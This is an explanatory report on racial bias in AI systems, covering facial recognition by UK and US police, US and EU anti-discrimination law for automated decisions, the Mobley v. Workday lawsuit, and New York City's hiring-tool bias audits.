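Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before it was disclosed, according to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey reported on in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher match threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the next month.

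The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number producing a lead would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. It is not known how many of the lost leads were correct. In laboratory tests, a stricter threshold removed many false matches and few true ones, so many of the lost leads may have been wrong. But blurred footage lowers the scores of true matches too, so the police forces' complaint that the tool had become much less useful is plausible.

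The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, the same thresholds that produced large racial gaps.

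The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the faces, and neither may treat a match as evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. Nobody has counted the people police questioned because of a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the regulator had heard of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

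The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches, for any group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. (Each company has its own scale, so these numbers are not comparable with Cognitec's.)

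The laboratory also tested the new algorithm at thresholds outside that range to see where it would fail. At a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches, the false match rates differed significantly by age but not by race. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of people, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. For Black women the figure was 90.2%. The new algorithm therefore has a range in which users don't have to accept more of one error to reduce the other, at least with clear photographs and 180,000 reference images. If poor footage or a larger database narrows that range, the gap in missed matches could return. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026.

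### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a *watchlist* of people police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use an NEC algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested for them. The test implied about one false alert per 6,000 people at the Met's default match threshold of 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. There were no false alerts at 0.64, but there were more at 0.58 and 0.56, and Black people were wrongly flagged more often than others at those settings. South Wales usually used 0.62. Tony Mansfield, who worked on the test, told members of Parliament that he believed police did not use the low settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

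Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests following live deployments. The system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black. According to force figures reported in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the rest for less than five minutes. The system produced about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a far lower rate than the test implied at a threshold of 0.6. One possible explanation is that the Met used a stricter threshold.

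The Met called the racial imbalance in the false alerts statistically insignificant and pointed to the small sample. That is hard to accept without knowing what the force compared the alerts with. In Northumberland Park, one of the deployment areas that the Greater London Authority lists, 36% of residents are Black. If the same share of the people scanned were Black, and everyone scanned had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about 0.6% of the time. About half of the people scanned would have to be Black for chance to be a reasonable explanation by the usual 5% standard. The imbalance could still have a cause other than the algorithm, such as who was on the watchlist.

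Two more recent trials had quite different yields:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Met, all live deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, six-month pilot | over 470,000 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, London rail trial | over 500,000 | none directly from the system |

The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the rail figures come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The rail trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match. These counts do not measure missed matches, because police do not know how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised.

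The rate of correct matches can also differ by race. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. In the National Physical Laboratory's separate test of the same technology, the system was most likely to recognise Black men on the watchlist and least likely to recognise White men, though the difference was not statistically significant. With such a gap, police would catch a larger share of the Black people they are looking for than of the White people, even if the software never made a false match.

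### How false matches led to arrests in the United States

The newest count of Americans whom police wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match is 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (10 June 2026). The ACLU is a civil liberties organisation that represents some of them. The true number is at least 16 if one includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 in Kentucky, a state missing from the ACLU's list. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank in question. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed in November 2026.

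By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition errors, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Some cases take years to become public, so the increase in the count does not mean that these arrests have doubled in frequency. The OECD entry notes that the full number is unknown because disclosure requirements are limited.

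Robert Dillon's case shows how a false match can survive human checks. In 2024, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the local sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance images through a statewide search system, which returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match.

Police then put Dillon's photograph in a lineup, and a restaurant employee picked him. They obtained an arrest warrant based on the face recognition match and the employee's identification. According to the ACLU, they did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, that Dillon said he had never been to the city, or that licence plate cameras had not recorded his car nearby. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

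The lineup seemed to confirm the match but added little independent evidence. In a lineup of six photographs, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in six. But the software chose this suspect because his face resembles the one in the footage, and the other five people are fillers. A witness who roughly remembers the culprit will therefore tend to pick the suspect, whether or not he is guilty. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that lineups of this kind contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

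In other cases an officer only compared the two faces, which has the same weakness. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a still image to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, which made the software's guess look like the result of a police investigation.

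Officers also had evidence that should have stopped some of these arrests. Yu and Wessler describe a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, and a man who was eight inches taller than the suspect. Fargo police used a match from a neighbouring department's software, not the state database, in the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud in North Dakota. The city's police chief first defended the investigation's safeguards and then apologised (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Lipps's lawsuit alleges that police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

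Rules against relying on a match alone have not prevented such arrests. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's own policy treated matches only as leads. British safeguards are based on a similar rule, but two trained people are also supposed to review each result.

### Whom police search for

A face recognition algorithm that is equally accurate for Black and White people would still harm one group more if police used it more often on that group. Suppose 0.1% of searches produce a false match, whatever the suspect's race. If police run 10,000 searches for Black suspects and 2,000 for White suspects, they can expect 10 false matches for Black suspects and 2 for White suspects.

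The National Physical Laboratory tried to separate the two effects for the old police database algorithm. It took the searches for people who were not in the database and reweighted them to match different mixes of suspects. The table adds together its figures for Black men and women. The last two columns give the Black share of the people the software wrongly returned as the best match.

| Mix of people searched for | Black share of searches | Black share of false best matches, no threshold | Same, threshold 0.70 |
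|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, Black and White in equal numbers | 33% | 35% | 49% |
| Population of England and Wales | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| People arrested | 10% | 14% | 25% |

The algorithm and the database seem to affect the Black share of false matches more than the choice between population and arrest figures does. At a threshold of 0.70, when searches match the population (second row), Black people make up 4% of searches and 20% of false matches. Using the arrest figures instead raises their share of false matches only to 25%. The database contributes because a third of its photographs were of Black people, so some searches for White or Asian suspects returned a Black person. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the difference between the first row and the others, but the first row assumes equal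 numbers of searches for each group, which no police force makes.

The racial makeup of a watchlist can have a similar effect with live cameras. Suppose the software is equally accurate for each racial group and confuses people only with others in their own group. If 36% of passers-by are Black and the rest are White, a watchlist with equal numbers of Black and White people would result in 36% of false alerts being for Black passers-by. With a watchlist that is 70% Black, that share rises to 57%, and it would no longer be surprising if eight out of ten false alerts were for Black people.

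Police also choose where to put the cameras. More than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with a relatively high proportion of Black residents, according to the Greater London Authority. The force attributes racial imbalances in alerts to its focus on crime hotspots. South West Londoner disputes this, because arrests from live face recognition do not follow the distribution of offences across London.

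Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after face recognition errors were Black, though Dillon and Williams are White. Higher false match rates for Black people would produce that pattern, but so would more searches for Black suspects or more Black faces in the databases. Without the number of searches for each group, nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed.

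## Which laws apply to discrimination by AI systems

Civil rights statutes are the main protection against racial discrimination by AI systems in the United States. Congress passed them decades before employers and lenders used such systems, and they are still in force in December 2026. But federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that covers unintended disparities, so people who suffer them now depend more on private lawsuits and on the states.

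### Employment, credit and housing

Three federal statutes cover most hiring and lending decisions:

| Statute | Decisions it covers | Status of disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Hiring, promotion, dismissal | The Supreme Court accepted them in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991 |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Renting and selling homes, mortgages | The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 |
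| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974, extended to race in 1976) | All kinds of credit | The Supreme Court has never ruled on them, and the federal regulator has rejected them since July 2026 |

Mortgages fall under both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Credit cards, car loans and small business loans usually fall only under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders also generally may not record applicants' race for these loans, which makes a disparity harder to prove.

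Police use of face recognition is harder to challenge as discrimination. Under the US Constitution's equal protection guarantee, a plaintiff has to show that officials intended to discriminate, and a higher false match rate for Black people does not show intent. People wrongly arrested after a false match therefore rely mainly on the Constitution's ban on unreasonable seizures.

### The steps of a disparate-impact case

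The disparate impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than White ones, and the company had no evidence that the requirements measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited them, even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

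Suppose an employer's screening model advances 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. Under Title VII, the rejected applicants must first identify the practice that caused the gap and support the claim with statistics. The impact ratio here is 0.60, which would normally be enough statistical support if chance cannot easily explain the gap. If they cannot separate the parts of the employer's process, they may challenge the process as a whole, which helps when nobody outside the company knows how a model weighs its inputs.

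The employer must then prove that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For an AI system, this usually means showing that people with higher scores do the job better. Training a model to find applicants who resemble current staff does not by itself show this.

Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In this example, it might be another model that predicts performance about as well but advances 48 White and 42 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.875. Such alternatives can exist, as the makers of the health-care algorithm showed when they tested a new prediction target. Finding one usually requires the training data, which applicants can get only through a lawsuit.

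A court that upholds a disparate-impact claim under Title VII can award back pay and order the defendant to change the practice. Congress allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only in cases of intentional discrimination.

### Executive Order 14281 and what agencies did next

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine and to review their pending cases. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact under Title VII, but they have lost much of the government's help in doing so.

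The EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money, which include many police departments. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its regulations on discriminatory effects. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its rule in July. Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had cut back its use of disparate impact.

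Besides planning to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, the EEOC voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also proposed ending employers' reports on the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Investigators can use these reports to decide which employers to examine, though the reports do not record who applied or how a model scored the applicants.

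### The credit regulator's reversal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. According to its official commentary, borrowers could use the test to challenge even neutral factors in a credit-scoring system.

The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deleted the test and added a statement that the Act does not recognise it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule also bars lenders from using race to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, which some lenders had set up for groups with poor access to loans.

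The bureau's argument rests on the wording of the credit statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of those who take them, and that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain such language. The credit statute makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, and the bureau found nothing in it about effects.

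The statute's legislative history supports reading it to cover disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau acknowledged this evidence but gave more weight to the text. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Some opponents argued that the Supreme Court had already read similar wording in other statutes to cover disparate impact.

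Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Even if the plaintiffs win, borrowers may struggle to recover anything for loans they were refused in the meantime, because the Act protects lenders that follow a bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

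### State rules on AI and disparate impact

Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment decisions. As of 1 January 2026, an employer violates the Act if its use of AI has the *effect* of discriminating against a protected group, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for race, though many other proxies are possible.

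Illinois has not settled the details of its notice requirement. Draft rules would require employers to name the tool and its vendor, list the data the tool processes, and keep records for four years, but as of June 2026 the state had postponed its hearing on them. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, the draft rules do not require bias audits.

Under Connecticut's new law, SB5, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, says this provision takes effect on 1 October 2026 and calls it the strictest of its kind in any state. That seems overstated, since Title VII has never excused an employer because software made the decision. SB5 also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing, which gives employers a reason to test. Its notice requirements start in October 2027.

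California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations, effective 1 October 2025, that apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems, including online games and tests that assess applicants. Employers must keep the related records for four years. In a lawsuit, either side can use the presence or absence of anti-bias testing as evidence.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Users also had to assess their systems' impact and let people appeal against adverse decisions. In August 2025 legislators delayed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves another session to renegotiate the law. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect what Colorado employers must do now.

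Some states have strengthened disparate-impact law in general. New Jersey adopted detailed rules in late 2025 that lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association call the most expansive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

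### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding. The order named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force AI models to give false answers.

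The order did not itself suspend any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. AI rules would also be difficult to separate from ordinary civil rights law. If a court struck down Illinois's AI amendment, employers there would still have to follow the rest of the state's Human Rights Act.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider must manage its risks, check the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act sets no numerical threshold for disparities comparable to the four-fifths rule.

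These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in an amending regulation adopted on 29 May 2026, according to the Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for hiring and credit systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. Most other parts of the Act began to apply in August 2026 as planned.

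One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's demands are excessive and that the EU has only delayed them, leaving them largely in place.

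Until then, job applicants and borrowers in the EU have some protection under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which prohibits *indirect discrimination*, a close counterpart of disparate impact. Under the directive, a neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. But the directive does not require companies to document their models or check their data in advance, so a rejected applicant may never learn that there is something to challenge.

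### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case concerns who is liable when an employer buys its screening software from another company. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

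Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. Title VII applies to employers and their agents, and in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. If employers had given Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as Mobley alleged, the company could be liable for discrimination in that work. Lin rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she ruled that a vendor can be liable without deciding whether Workday was.

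In June 2026 Judge Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California law. She ruled that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for the claims, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Such claims matter more as federal agencies pull back from disparate-impact enforcement, because California has its own disparate-impact rules.

The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. Judge Lin provisionally approved a group action for the age discrimination claims in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. News reports sometimes give this figure without making clear that it covers only the age claims, not the race claims. The plaintiffs have asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

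Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that the classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, each of which configured the software for itself. The lawsuit challenges three features, which came from two developers and used different training data. Workday also contends that most people in the age group have no evidence that any of these features scored them.

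The pymetrics records give some support to the argument about different employers, since adverse impact on Black applicants varied from job to job. But if every applicant had to sue separately, few could afford the statistical analysis that a disparate-impact case needs.

Workday also makes a weaker argument. It points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes in their declarations, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that a rejection is not evidence of AI screening, but not whether the features changed how often applicants of each race were rejected. Determining that would require comparing selection rates by race with and without the features.

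No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters of the doctrine argue that it covers harm nobody intended. A law against disparate treatment alone would probably not apply to the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, because its makers did not set out to disadvantage anyone. Such a law would cover a lender that deliberately chose a proxy for race, but if a model learns to use the proxy without anyone choosing it, a plaintiff may be unable to identify anyone who meant to discriminate. Many opponents of the CFPB's rule said that, for this reason, the spread of AI in lending made the doctrine more important.

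Critics reply that the threat of liability pushes companies towards decisions based on race. The best-known example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost no Black candidates had scored high enough, and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful disparate treatment of the mostly White firefighters who had done well.

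The CFPB raised the same concern about lenders and added that uncertainty about racial effects might deter them from trying new or cheaper methods. The Mortgage Bankers Association is now making the argument in court against New Jersey's rules. The association says lenders can comply with the rules only in a way that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

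How far this objection applies to AI depends on how a developer reduces the disparity. Adding points to Black applicants' scores, or giving them a lower cut-off, would treat individuals differently by race, and Congress banned both for employment tests in 1991. Replacing a poor prediction target, such as medical cost, applies the same rule to every patient and can make the model work better. Procedures like the one at pymetrics are harder to classify, because staff used racial data to choose between models that did not use race as an input.

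The business necessity defence should also limit the pressure on companies, because it lets an employer keep a model with a large disparity if the scores predict job performance. But proving this is expensive, so a cautious employer may prefer to adjust its numbers. The size of the problem is unknown. The CFPB expected its rule to reduce lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure, but the Government Accountability Office notes that the bureau lacked the data to estimate by how much.

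## New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to publish a yearly comparison of how those tools treat applicants of different races and sexes. The law sets no limit on the disparity a tool may have, and employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. Few have published an audit, and many of those audits are too incomplete to show whether a tool disadvantages anyone.

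### Which tools count

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to *automated employment decision tools*. These use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The law covers screening at any stage, if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time or is remote but attached to one. An employer does not need an audit to search a database of CVs for people to contact, because those people have not yet applied.

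The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

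Suppose two employers buy the same model. The first weights the model's score at 40% and an interview and references at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the interview at 40% and the score and references at 30% each, so it does not. The score could determine the outcome of many applications at both companies, and applicants normally cannot see the weights.

### Who audits, and with what data

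The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Employers hire their own auditors, and the city does not approve or license auditors. One commenter on DCWP's web page for the draft rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warned that an unregulated auditing industry might favour large clients. A vendor may also arrange a single audit for several customers, but each employer remains legally responsible for having one.

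Auditors normally have to use *historical data*, records of the tool's use on real applicants. They may pool records from several employers, even if those employers hired for different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide a disparity or create one. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use *test data*, which the rule defines as any data that is not historical. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The published summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from. Employers that do not ask applicants for their race can use this exception too. Auditors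 may not infer race from names or other information, although researchers studying lending often do.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate* instead:

scoring rate = number in the group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ number in the group

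The impact ratio then compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own ratio. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's size and rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

The required calculation compares how often each group scores above the median, so it can miss a disparity at an employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants take a test, and 50 from each group score above the median. The required calculation gives an impact ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are White and 4 are Black, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

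### What the employer publishes

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website. The summary gives the data source, the size, rate and ratio of each group, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, objected that this wait would slow the hiring of nurses and other staff. But an employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days once, and then use the tool for every later vacancy.

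The notice must explain how applicants can request another selection process, but the city's rule does not require the employer to provide one. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this protection by describing applicants as having a right to opt out.

### What happens when a ratio is low

Local Law 144 requires no action when a ratio is low. The city's rule illustrates this with an invented employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". The table shows the four largest racial or ethnic groups in the example.

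| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |

Three of the four groups fall below the four-fifths threshold. The significance test described at the start gives a *z* of about 2.2 for White applicants, which is enough to count as adverse impact, and about 1.1 for Black applicants, a gap that chance could easily produce. The rule does not require this test, and the employer could publish the table and keep using the tool.

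Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 penalises only missing audits, summaries and notices. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets the fine at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

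### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use a covered tool, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. They might also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or have decided to keep a completed audit private. A few may have posted audits that the students did not find. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, but a job seeker cannot distinguish between them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether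 an employer is violating the law because they cannot tell whether the law applies to that employer.

Of the 391 employers in the sample, 18 (5%) posted an audit, but the compliance rate among employers covered by the law is unknown because it depends on how many used a covered tool. Compliance would be 90% if only 20 did and 6% if 300 did. Surveys suggest that AI is common in hiring, which makes very high compliance unlikely, but they do not measure how many employers use tools that meet the city's narrow definition.

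Employers also have a reason to avoid auditing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish. Employers with poor results may therefore be less likely to post them, so published audits may show better results than the tools in general use would.

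### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some organisations had also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

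Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit reports 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of the two. Three of these equal 1 because the most selected group in each set is the one the others are compared with. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

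The 53% is also not the share of tools that disadvantaged Black applicants. Gerchick and colleagues treated each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, and found a low ratio in 23% of the sets. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's selection or scoring rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed fewer clear patterns. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in very small groups.

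Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. Some of the test data had no connection with real applicants, and in at least one audit the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group the same chance of scoring above the median, so with enough invented applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool scores real people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

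The audits had other problems:

- 86% gave no identifiable date for when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires.
- 62% did not identify the job. The law does not require this, but without it a reader cannot tell whether an audit covers the position they want.
- 54% contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the most selected group should be the comparison. Most of these were audits by DCI Consulting Group of tools from the vendor HireVue, which used a different comparison group in some calculations.

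Several employers' reports on HireVue tools also appeared to repeat the same results, so the 116 audits are not all independent. The rules allow employers to share an audit, but readers could not easily tell when they had.

Some auditors still drew firm conclusions. One firm declared that tools had "passed", even where data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool failed on any point.

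### What missing data could hide

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. The city's method leaves these people out of the calculation. To show how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for each impact ratio. Suppose *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would be somewhere between two extremes:

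lowest rate = *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*)

highest rate = (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The first is the rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the second is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each by the rate of the most selected group gives the bounds for the impact ratio.

For example, a tool selects 50 of 100 known Black applicants and 55% of White applicants, and 100 applicants are of unknown race:

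| The 100 unknown applicants | Black selection rate | Ratio to the White rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 0.91 |
| All Black and all rejected | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% | 0.45 |
| All Black and all selected | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 1.36 |

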